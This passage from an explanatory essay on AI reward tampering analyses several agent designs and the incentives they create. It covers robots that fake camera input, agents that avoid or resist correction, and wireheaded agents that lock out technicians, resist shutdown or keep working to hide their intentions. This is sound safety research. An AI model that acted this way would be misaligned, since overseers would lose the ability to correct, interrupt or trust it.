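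The agent's plans may still conflict from one step to the next, because at each step it uses the function in force at that step. It might move rocks into a goal area, then find that its function has changed and take them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently. A TI-considering agent, which is the same as the realistic agent, predicts the goals its later selves will pursue and plans accordingly. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions, even though later functions will replace it.

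The TI-ignoring agent evaluates the future the same way the ignorant agent does. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues considered the ignorant agent's indifference to modification dangerous because the agent might damage itself. In the later work, the same indifference is useful because it leaves people free to correct the agent.

### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

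Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so the correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but at the start they are reversed. Each setting has its own square on the grid, and the agent flips the setting between −1 and +1 by stepping there. If the agent steps on the user's square, both settings change to their correct values, but the agent can avoid this by walking around the user.

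| Agent | Final setting for rocks | Final setting for diamonds | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | +1 | −1 | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | −1 | +1 | Diamonds |

Together, one rock and one diamond in the goal area earn 0 under both the original settings and the correct ones, but 2 if both settings are +1. The standard agent therefore sets both to +1 and then collects everything it can.

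The TI-considering agent scores the future with its original, mistaken function. If it visited the user, its later self would gather diamonds and leave the rocks, which the original function counts as a loss. It therefore avoids the user and the correction its designers wanted it to receive. It also doesn't tamper with the settings itself. Flipping the one for diamonds would lead its later self to deliver diamonds, and the original function deducts a point for each.

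The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or visit the settings. It sets out to fetch rocks, and the direct route from its starting square passes over the user. The settings change, and from then on it gathers diamonds as intended.

This success depends on the layout of the grid. If the user stood in a far corner, the TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. If one of the settings lay on the direct route instead, the agent would step on it just as readily. Indifference to correction is better than resistance, but the user still has to reach the agent. The three outcomes are deductions about optimal agents. Everitt and colleagues say that experiments still need to check whether practical algorithms behave as intended.

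They think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow it, may naturally be TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally be TI-considering.

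### Conditions on the reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the incentive to tamper only if the reward function meets certain conditions. One is that it must be private, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, it is not private, and the agent might edit it to convince them that it will cooperate. Similarly, an agent facing blackmail might give itself an enormous penalty for paying and make sure the blackmailer knew about it. If this ended the threat, the edit would be worthwhile even by the original function. Hibbard's assumption that the environment cannot read the agent's program excludes the same cases.

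The function must also be uninformative, meaning that knowing which function is in use doesn't help the agent predict what will happen in the world. Suppose the cleaning robot could learn something useful about the office from how the manager responds when the robot's reward function changes. A TI-considering robot might then edit the function just to see her response. A TI-ignoring robot can avoid this problem if it plans as if its later selves will never see the later functions, because it would then expect to learn nothing from the edit.

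Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that the reward at a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment and not on which reward function is then in force. If the robot's designers deduct a point whenever somebody corrects its reward function, the robot's current function gives a lower score to any future that contains a correction. Even a TI-ignoring robot then has a reason to keep away from the manager.

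Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions may not fully hold in many settings, and that designers will have to judge each case separately.

### Learning the intended goal

An agent could also have a reason to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a direct learning agent, which tries to maximise the reward function its designers intended and treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that function is. In the gridworld, if the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would learn nothing about what the user wants by flipping the settings itself.

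In a related design, the agent predicts what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that function. The agent cannot gain by manipulating the user, because the function depends on how the user would have responded to the safe policy.

Both designs give the agent a reason to seek information, and it might do so in harmful ways, for example by forcibly interrogating the user. Direct learning also requires the designers to supply a model of how the user's corrections relate to the user's wishes. The agent cannot learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended reward. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such agents TI-ignoring about changes to their own learning process, so that the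 user could replace the process if it caused trouble.

### A protected function with false inputs

So far, the robot's reward function has been able to check the floor directly. In practice it works from a camera image, so the reading Oₜ takes the place of the state Sₜ:

Σ R(Oₜ; Θₖ), for t from k + 1 to m.

A robot that judges future outcomes by its current reward function Θₖ gains nothing by editing that function, but it can still change its observations Oₜ. The function already gives it full reward for looking at a picture taped over its lens, so it has no need to edit the function.

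Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the chess example. Their theorem shows that a realistic agent will not replace its utility function, but does not establish whether the agent will alter the chess program to receive a high reward without winning. Schmidhuber describes a task in which an agent maximises reward by repeating one action, as fast as possible and forever, that stimulates a pleasure centre. A Gödel machine given this task may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, and still do exactly what its original utility function rewards.

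Hibbard notes that Proposition 4 is not specific to any one type of utility function. It therefore also covers an agent that values only the reward it observes, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker. This agent would refuse to replace its utility function but would still use the delusion box. It would also have a reason to stop its designers from changing its goal, because with a different goal it might turn the box off.

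## Making the sensors a terminal value, and the false scenes this still allows

Protecting the reward function doesn't stop the cleaning robot from tampering with its camera, so designers might make the camera a terminal value as well. The robot would then have a reason to leave the camera alone. Whether this helps depends on what the robot values about the camera. It could value certain readings, such as pictures of a clean floor. It could value the camera's physical integrity, meaning that nobody has cut its wires, changed its software or swapped its parts. Or it could value the camera's accuracy, meaning that the readings match the floor.

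| What the robot values | What this discourages | What this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that show a clean floor | Letting the picture look dirty | Rewiring the camera, or showing it a photograph |
| An intact camera | Rewiring the camera | Showing it a photograph |
| An accurate camera | Rewiring the camera, or showing it a photograph | Leaving the floor dirty |

Valuing readings offers no protection, because it is what gave Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent a reason to use the delusion box.

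Valuing the camera's integrity offers some protection, but integrity needs a definition. If it means that nothing about the camera may change, the robot cannot wipe a smear off its own lens. If it means that the camera must keep working to its specification, the robot can wipe the lens, but it can also put a photograph in front of the lens, since the camera would still work as specified.

### A penalty for altering the camera

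Suppose the robot is choosing what to do for the next hour. The numbers here are invented. The reward function scores the camera's picture from 0 to 1, and the robot subtracts a penalty for its own effort. Cleaning brings the score to 0.8, since the mop misses the corners, and has an effort penalty of 0.3. Rewiring the camera to output a stored picture brings the score to 1, with a penalty of 0.05. Putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens also brings the score to 1, with a penalty of 0.1.

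| Action | Score | Cost | Total | Total with a penalty of 1 for altering the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rewire the camera | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Put up a photograph | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without a penalty, the robot rewires the camera. If the designers deduct 1 for altering the camera, rewiring becomes the worst of the three options and the robot puts up the photograph instead. Any penalty above 0.05 would cause the same switch. Raising it to 1,000 would make no further difference, because a robot that uses the photograph never incurs the penalty.

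The robot would clean if using the photograph lowered its score by more than 0.5, or if the designers deducted more than 0.4 for using photographs. But a penalty for photographs wouldn't cover a video screen or a small model of the office, which the robot could try next. The designers would have to think of each of these in advance.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe how an agent might discover that a false scene works. In their example, as described in an article in The Decoder, a box displays a number and a camera reads the number to the agent as its reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether the reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it receives the number on the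 paper as its reward, it rules out the box and then pursues whatever number the camera sees.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that, under a few assumptions they consider plausible, any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback will have the same flaw. The cleaning robot can run the test with little effort and without altering the camera, so a penalty for altering the camera would not discourage it from doing so.

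### What makes an input false

The definition of input tampering from Everitt and colleagues covers the photograph as well as the rewired camera. They write the reading at step t as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ).

Here Sₜ contains the features that matter for the task, such as the dirt, and Θᴼₜ describes how those features produce a reading. Sweeping the floor changes Sₜ, while rewiring the camera or putting up a photograph changes Θᴼₜ.

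They loosely suggest that the relationship between features and reading is the effect that changing a relevant feature would have on the reading soon afterwards. For example, somebody might spill coffee on the office floor. If the robot had swept the floor and left the camera alone, the next picture would show the coffee. If it had rewired the camera or put up a photograph, the picture would stay the same. All three pictures might have been identical before the spill, in which case studying them would not have revealed what the robot had done. Inspecting the camera would have exposed the rewiring but not the photograph.

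The definition requires the designers to decide what the task is about. A photograph is a physical object in the office, like the dirt, and it belongs in Θᴼₜ only because the designers have decided that the task is about dirt. They will also find the relationship between the floor and the sensor reading harder to check than the reward function. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a reward function takes a string of bits, so an engineer can give it any input and see what comes out. The relationship between floor and reading takes a state of the world as its input, and an engineer cannot arrange every possible office to see what picture results.

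Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with another version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on one particular square, a fake diamond appears on one of the four tiles in its view. Another square adds fake rocks. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to part of the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent walks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

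The agent could earn reward without faking anything by stepping up, stepping right and stopping, which puts the grid's one real diamond in the goal area. But it gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function works as its designers wrote it, but it counts diamonds that do not exist. As with the earlier grid, this is a deduction about an optimal agent, not a result from training.

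The fakes also put the agent at a disadvantage, because it can no longer see the tiles they cover. When the agent and the reward function share a view, the agent may need accurate information to plan, which gives it less incentive to tamper. The incentive is stronger if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can tamper with that camera and still see where it is going. In the office example, sharing a camera would protect the floor only if the robot still needed to see, and it has little need to if it can collect the full score by sitting behind its photograph for an hour.

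### Counting the scene as part of the camera

The designers could extend the rule to count the scene in front of the lens as part of the sensor, so that a robot that changes the scene is penalized for altering its sensor. This would penalize the robot for using the photograph, but also for actually cleaning, because cleaning changes the scene too.

Suppose the robot in the example can also leave the office alone, which gives a score of 0.2 with no deductions. If p is this rule's penalty for altering the camera or the scene, the totals are 0.95 − p for rewiring, 0.9 − p for the photograph, 0.5 − p for cleaning, and 0.2 for doing nothing. When p is below 0.75, the robot goes back to rewiring the camera, because the penalty now lowers all three ways of raising the score equally. When p is above 0.75, the robot does nothing, so no value of p makes cleaning the best choice.

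Making the penalty depend on how much of the scene changes doesn't help. If the designers measure the change in the office itself, the robot gets a larger penalty for cleaning the floor than for using the photograph, because the floor is larger. If they measure it in the camera's picture, the two penalties are about the same, since the photograph shows what a clean floor would look like. The designers might instead exempt any change that the robot makes with its mop, but the robot could then use the mop to push dirt under a desk, where the camera can't see it.

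Only cleaning removes the dirt, so the rule has to refer to the dirt to separate cleaning from the photograph. Suppose the designers deduct the difference between the score and the true cleanliness of the floor, which is 0.2 before cleaning and 0.8 afterwards. The deduction is 0.8 for the other two robots, so the one with the photograph gets 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the one that rewires its camera gets 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15. The robot that cleans has no deduction and keeps its 0.5. Cleaning now earns the most, although the rule never refers to the camera.

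But this calculation uses the true cleanliness of the floor. If the designers could measure that reliably, they could reward the robot for it directly and would not need a rule about the camera. If they measure it with a second camera, the robot could put a false scene in front of that one too.

In a simulation, designers do have this information. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so it counts rugs and bare floor alike. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24.

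Osei trained a neural network on the sensor's count, with extra guidance to help it find the dirt and the bin. After 500 practice episodes, the agent covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin, and the sensor's count was 23. Another agent received a penalty for every patch it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. After 800 episodes, it covered nothing and delivered two patches, again with a count of 23. It was still carrying a third patch when the 40 steps ran out, and the fourth was on the floor.

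The penalty works because it accounts for every way to raise the count in this small world. A patch that stops looking dirty is in the bin, under a rug, or still in the agent's grip. Osei therefore proves that, in any episode,

rise in the sensor's count = patches delivered + penalised events.

If the agent could also hold a photograph in front of the sensor, the count would rise without a delivery or a penalised event, and the equation would no longer hold. The penalty also depends on the simulator, which records the dirt under each rug. An office robot that relied on the cheap sensor would not have this record.

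The experiment is weaker evidence for the penalty itself. The penalised agent trained for longer, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the unpenalised agent, even with the penalty still in force. Both agents also trained and ran on one fixed layout. The figures for the unpenalised agent don't quite agree, since a final count of 23 implies a rise of three, but the paper's check of the equation gives two.

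A rule could also refer to what the agent has done. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed strategy reliably performs the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent's history matches that strategy. In the fake-diamond grid, it would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. They accept that this isn't much use in practice, because designers who already knew the right steps could program the agent to take them.

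### Accuracy without cleaning

A robot that valued only its camera's accuracy would leave both the wiring and the scene in front of the lens alone, at least if it could tell when a reading was wrong. It would also have no reason to clean, because a camera that shows a dirty floor as dirty is already accurate. Cleaning carries a penalty of 0.3 and doesn't make the reading more accurate, so the robot does better by staying where it is.

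The robot might still change the office, but only to make it easier to measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the camera correctly identifies 90% of the patches of floor in a furnished office and 99% in an empty one. A robot that valued accuracy would have a reason to throw out the furniture. It might also lock the doors so that nobody could change the floor between pictures. An evenly filthy floor would suit it as well as a clean one, and better than a floor with a few faint stains that the camera sometimes misses. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent had a similar preference when it chose to look at a black screen, though it simplified only its inputs, whereas the robot would simplify the office.

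Adding accuracy to the robot's other goals to avoid this can go badly wrong, even though an accurate camera helps the robot to clean. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in an environment with only three states.

The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and enters a middle state. There it loses 1 and can stay or move on to a goal state worth M. From the goal it returns to the common state. If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the agent takes 102 steps on average to complete one cycle and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step.

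Now suppose the designers know that the middle state leads to the goal, and give the agent a reward of 1 for being there. The agent would now collect 21 every 102 steps by going round, or about 0.21 a step, but it collects 1 a step by staying in the middle state, so it stays there forever. Under the true reward it loses 1 a step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

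Their extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent using a learned reward function. It rewarded states from which the agent was likely to do well, including the top rung of the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

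According to Marklund and colleagues, the problem arises when an agent can reach the goal only occasionally but can return to the means whenever it likes. The cleaning robot may be in this position, since it can recalibrate its camera at any time but can remove a stain only once. The comparison is inexact, though, because the agent in the middle state has to choose between staying and moving on, while the robot can usually keep its camera accurate and clean as well. A reward for accuracy would trap the robot only if calibration took time away from cleaning.

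The designers might also reward clean readings only when they are accurate. A clean reading is accurate only if the floor is clean, so this amounts to rewarding a clean floor. That is the right goal, but the robot then has to judge whether a reading is accurate, and all its evidence about the floor comes through its sensors.

### Why the robot might resist a repair

A robot that values its present camera may resist having it repaired or replaced. Suppose the lens is scratched and a technician wants to install a new camera. Cleaning would then score 0.9 an hour instead of 0.8, because the new camera would show that the corners are clean. If the designers deduct 1 whenever the camera changes, whoever changes it, the robot loses 1 at once and gains an extra 0.1 for each hour of cleaning. It could instead lock the technician out, which would lower its score by 0.2. Assuming that cleaning is its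 only way to raise the score, it will lock the door unless it plans at least eight hours ahead. If the designers deduct 1 for every hour in which the original camera is missing, it will lock the door however far ahead it plans.

Everitt and colleagues show that a similar form of resistance may arise in a TI-considering agent, which protects its reward function. If its reward depends on what its world model represents, the agent may also have an instrumental goal to preserve that model. A different model might represent the same beliefs differently, and a fixed reward function could then evaluate them incorrectly.

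That agent preserves its world model because the model helps it get something else, whereas the robot here values the intact camera for its own sake. The robot's current goals already count replacing the camera as a loss, so it would still have a reason to resist even if it were made TI-ignoring, meaning that it planned as if its current goals would govern all its later actions.

The designers could deduct points only when the robot itself alters the camera. The robot would then have no reason to lock out the technician, but it would have no reason to protect the camera from anyone else either. It could also ask the technician to install a camera that always shows a clean floor, and it would lose no points.

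Valuing accuracy should make the robot more willing to accept a better camera, but it still has to recognise that the camera is better. If it checks the new readings against beliefs it formed with the scratched lens, the new camera will seem wrong wherever the readings and beliefs disagree.

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes another approach, in which designers adjust an agent's reward so that the agent is indifferent to a chosen feature of its environment. One use is to make sure people can switch the agent off. The adjustments are fairly simple, and designers could apply them even to a reward function too complex to understand fully. The indifference should last even if the agent becomes much more capable than the people who control it.

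The designers could offset whatever the robot expects to gain or lose from an approved camera replacement. The robot would then have no reason to lock the door, but it would also have no reason to report a scratched lens. The designers would also have to specify what counts as approval. If the robot could forge the approval, it could replace the camera with one of its own choosing and avoid the penalty.

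### What a penalty for tampering can achieve

A penalty for altering the camera may still be worth having. It removes the easiest way to cheat, and whether that is enough depends on how hard the next easiest is. In the example, the photograph took only slightly more effort than the rewiring. If the robot had to drive around the office, it would need a false scene that changed as it moved and matched the light from the windows. Once every false scene took an effort of more than 0.5, the robot would clean. Without the penalty, it would still rewire the camera, which takes an effort of only 0.05.

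*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how well a penalty can work when there is only one way to tamper. An agent in a small grid has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns rewards for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. In some versions of the experiment, an extra action sets all three needs to zero and earns the same reward as relieving them through those activities. This is input tampering, because the action changes only the need levels that the reward function reads.

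Metoyer trained 20 agents at each of several penalties for taking the extra action. Each agent had a different random seed, so chance events varied between training runs.

| Price of each use | Agents that learned the task | Median share of steps spent tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| Action not available | 20 of 20 | 0% |

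With a modest penalty of 0.1 for tampering, all 20 agents learned the task. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep tampering and fail to learn it. Seven did still tamper at least once per episode on average, but they reached the goal anyway. Agents with this penalty learned more slowly than agents without the tampering action.

The results do not carry over directly to the cleaning robot, because Metoyer's agents had little to gain from tampering. The three needs start at 0.5 each, and the reward for relieving them depends on the sum of their squares, so an agent can earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from them in an episode. Reaching the goal earns a separate reward, which the extra action cannot fake. Metoyer checked 200 layouts, and in each one some route to the goal earned more than any behaviour that did not reach it. The best strategy was to tamper once or twice and still complete the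 task.

The agents that faced no penalty for the extra action therefore did badly even by their own reward. They behaved almost at random and used the extra action on 6.1% of steps, while an agent choosing among the seven actions at random would have used it on about 14%. The penalty seems to have removed an obstacle to learning. By contrast, the cleaning robot with its photograph has nothing left to learn, because the photograph is its best option under its reward. Metoyer's agents also had no other way to tamper, so the experiment cannot show whether penalizing one method would have led them to use another.

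Even if a penalty for rewiring the camera only leads the robot to stage a false scene instead, people may find the deception easier to notice. A rewired camera looks normal from the outside, and the robot could make it output any history. Anyone who walks past can see a photograph on a stand and remove it in seconds. The intact camera will also have recorded the robot putting the photograph there, if anyone keeps the recording. But a robot that expects people to remove the photograph has a reason to hide it from them or keep them out of the room.

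## Why a self-deluded agent still acts on the outside world

A cleaning robot whose view is blocked by a photograph of a clean floor gets full reward at every step. Nothing it could do to the floor would raise that reward, so it might stop moving. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post, suggests that this would be the most common way for advanced AI to fail. The machine would "brick" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else. AISafety.info says that wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stopped, but warns that a powerful AI might act to keep people from ending it. The outcome depends on what could still take the reward away and how much the agent values later rewards.

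### The case that wireheading limits itself

*The Lebowski Theorem* tries to state as charitably as possible the argument that a superintelligent AI will never take on a task harder than hacking its own reward function. Its title is a joking name for this claim. In one example, an AI earns reward for the smiles its cameras detect, and critics worry that it would turn the solar system into microscopic smiling faces. But an AI that could do this could also make its cameras transmit pictures of smiles, or set its smile counter to the largest number the memory can hold. Either hack would be faster and more likely to work, and hacking seems to have the same advantages over any other catastrophic plan.

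The argument that wireheading makes AI safer is strongest as a claim about timing. An AI would probably be able to edit a number in its own memory well before it could overpower anyone, so it would disable itself before it became dangerous. Its developers would notice, because a wireheaded product does no work. Protecting the reward from tampering could then be a mistake, because it would remove a fault that stops systems before they become dangerous.

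Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could change its own rules and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* quotes Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved this by keeping the reward function's code separate from the code that Eurisko could modify.

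Nothing in this account suggests that Eurisko considered what Lenat would do in the morning. An agent that can predict this faces a different choice. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* pointed out that if an AI hacks its reward directly, somebody will turn it off within days, but if it first builds another AI to look after its reward, it can stay at the maximum until the sun burns out. The Lebowski claim is about how hard it is to reach the maximum by different routes, but a reward-maximising agent chooses between them by comparing the total reward from each.

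Developers are also unlikely to leave an inert system alone. They would fix the fault and try again, as Lenat did, until they had a system that worked or at least appeared to. Yampolskiy describes a similar effect among competing machines, in which those that wirehead stagnate while the others keep improving. He expects this effect to hold only up to about human-level intelligence, since a superintelligent system may have no competitors.

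### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first half of their paper, Ring and Orseau assumed that nothing could harm a deluded agent. In the second half, they put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. At each step the agent proposes the code to run next, but the environment decides what runs. This makes the agent mortal, in the sense that the environment can replace its code with code that no longer pursues its utility.

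"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the four earlier agents with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. This agent explores only to learn about dangers. It normally leaves the delusion box alone because it can't learn about threats from false inputs, but it will use the box if the environment attacks agents that don't.

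Statement 5 is that even a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe an environment with two actions, one that is safe and one that deletes the agent for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries the second action again, so it will not find out if that action later becomes harmless. Similarly, a robot that once lost power in a corridor might avoid the corridor forever, even after an electrician had repaired the faulty socket.

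Statement 6 concerns the reward-seeking agent, in a special case with two conditions. First, only two programs can ever run: the original agent, or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to give a reward of 0. Second, the agent can fake its reward without losing any information about the world. While the original code is running, the best it can do is program the box to give a reward of 1. If the environment replaces it with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact:

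u = 1 if and only if the code is still the original

This is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look the same number of steps ahead, so with full knowledge of their environment they behave identically.

Before a cleaning robot has a box that lets it alter its own sensor readings, its reward can vary with the dirt, the mop and the furniture. With the box, its reward is at the maximum at every step, so it can increase its total reward only by running for more steps. Dirt no longer matters to the robot, but the technician, the power supply and the building's owner do, because they can affect how long it runs.

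Ring and Orseau say that real reward-seeking agents with a delusion box can behave like this "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to eventually do the same. The special case is narrow, though, because a real robot could lose its reward with its code intact if somebody removed the photograph. It would have to protect the photograph and the camera as well. Statement 6 doesn't imply that the agent will be hostile. A survival agent has nothing to do in a world without threats, so the deluded robot would sit still there, as the hopeful view predicts.

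Other papers describe what a more capable agent might do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expects that after wireheading an agent "only attempts to protect its own existence". *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) says it might also run several copies of itself at high speed, and *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) says that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Besides Statement 6, these outcomes require a very capable agent that cares about the distant future and finds control safer than hiding.

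### Agents that cannot watch for danger

The reward-seeker can use the delusion box to fake its reward and still watch for danger. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker cannot do both at once, because they have to replace what they observe.

Ring and Orseau say the goal-seeker's behaviour depends heavily on its goal. It may look for a safe state before it turns on the delusion box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may instead pursue the real goal, unless this exposes it to more danger.

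The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, so it needs protection only until then. A robot whose goal is to see four clean rooms can't see its real surroundings during the four steps when it is viewing false pictures. After that, it has no more utility to gain or protect. Of the three agents that use the box, this one fits the hopeful view best.

The prediction-seeker can always gain from further correct predictions. Ring and Orseau consider a case with only one possible replacement, this time a simpleton that lets the real observations through. Those observations would be hard to predict, so the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement. But to spot a threat it has to look at the world, and each look may cause a prediction error. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may well choose the box.

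The knowledge-seeking agent, which mostly avoids the box, also has a reason to protect itself, because it needs its code intact to keep learning. According to Statement 7, however, it can't be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this with a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but being intact doesn't guarantee a surprise, so it still has to look at the world.

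### What a lower risk of interruption is worth

The value of self-protection is easy to calculate in a simple case. A deluded robot gets a reward of 1 per step, and after each step there is a probability h that somebody interrupts it for good, after which it gets nothing. It is certain of the first reward, gets the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Its expected total is

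1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h.

If h is 0.001, the robot expects a total reward of 1,000. Reducing h to 0.0001 raises that total to 10,000, even though the reward per step is already at its maximum. Another tenfold cut in the risk would raise it to 100,000, so the robot always has a reason to make itself safer.

The result is very different if the robot discounts the future. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

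1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With γ at 0.9, the same cut in risk raises the total only from about 9.91 to 9.99. The table's last column shows how many steps of reward the robot would give up for this cut if it had to take down its photograph while it built its defences and remained at the higher risk until it finished.

| Discount factor | Total at h = 0.001 | Total at h = 0.0001 | Steps of reward it would give up |
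|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 99 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | About 300 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 5,000 | About 1,550 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 2,300 |

Risky defences show the same pattern. Suppose a failed defence leads to immediate shutdown. The robot that doesn't discount would accept up to a 90% chance of failure, while the robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept at most about 0.8%.

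A patient robot might also go on cleaning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people who discover an AI's dangerous goals have a good reason to shut it down, so a capable, self-preserving AI may benefit from hiding its intentions. Suppose the deluded robot has faked only its reward and can still see the office. The effort penalty of 0.3 for cleaning would lower its reward to 0.7 per step. But if clean floors kept the owner from investigating and reduced h to 0.0001, the robot would expect a total reward of 7,000 instead of 1,000. This weakens the argument that developers would notice wireheading because the work stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot would stop cleaning, since continuing would lower its total from 9.91 to 6.99.

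The calculation also applies to the prediction-seeker's dilemma. If the agent looked at the world once every hundred steps and always predicted wrongly when it did, it would lose 1% of its utility. But if looking halved a per-step risk of 0.001, its expected number of correct predictions, without discounting, would rise from 1,000 to 1,980.

### Short horizons and imminent threats

As these figures suggest, designers could keep a deluded agent from acting against rare dangers by making it care only about the near future, but it would still act against immediate ones. The robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would never spend years securing the building, but it would bolt the door if it heard a technician unlocking it and expected a 50% chance of shutdown after the current step. Its expected total reward is about 5.5 if it does nothing and about 8.9 if it gives up one step's reward to bolt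 the door.

How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of each step. A discount factor of 0.9 makes an agent look roughly ten steps ahead, which is ten seconds for a robot that acts once a second and most of a year for a system that makes one decision a month. Short horizons also make agents less useful. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, much research aims to help AI systems plan further ahead, because this would let them do more kinds of work.

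### Capping the reward

Another reply is to limit how much reward the agent can gain. A limit on the reward per step removes the danger Yampolskiy describes, that an agent might turn ever more matter into memory to store a larger number. It doesn't remove the incentive in the calculation above, where the reward never exceeded 1. Extra time becomes worthless only if the limit applies to the total reward.

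In Metoyer's experiment, the total reward an agent can get from its artificial needs is limited to 0.75. Metoyer proves that this limit holds however long the episode lasts, because the agent loses reward whenever a need rises again. An agent that had set its needs to zero would therefore gain no more of this reward from extra time. But the limit did not prevent tampering, and the experiment does not test self-preservation, because the agents had no way to resist interruption.

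Operators could also give the agent what it values, so that it has little to gain from seizing control. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* imagines an AI called Alex that would refuse to trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. Its developers give it a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control. Alex then has a reason to seize control only if its chance of success is more than about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving the reward. If Alex is certain they will, it needs about a 99% chance of success, but if it is only 60% sure, the threshold falls to about 59%.

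The essay accepts that this won't work indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be almost certain of success. Alex might also have other, more ambitious goals that the payments don't satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes training an AI to want a good score on its current task, so that any reward hacking comes from a desire that people can easily satisfy. Once the user honestly promises the AI the maximum score whatever it does, this desire should no longer affect its behaviour. The proposal combines a capped reward with a short horizon. Both proposals depend on the AI believing the promise.

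### Making interruption harmless to the agent

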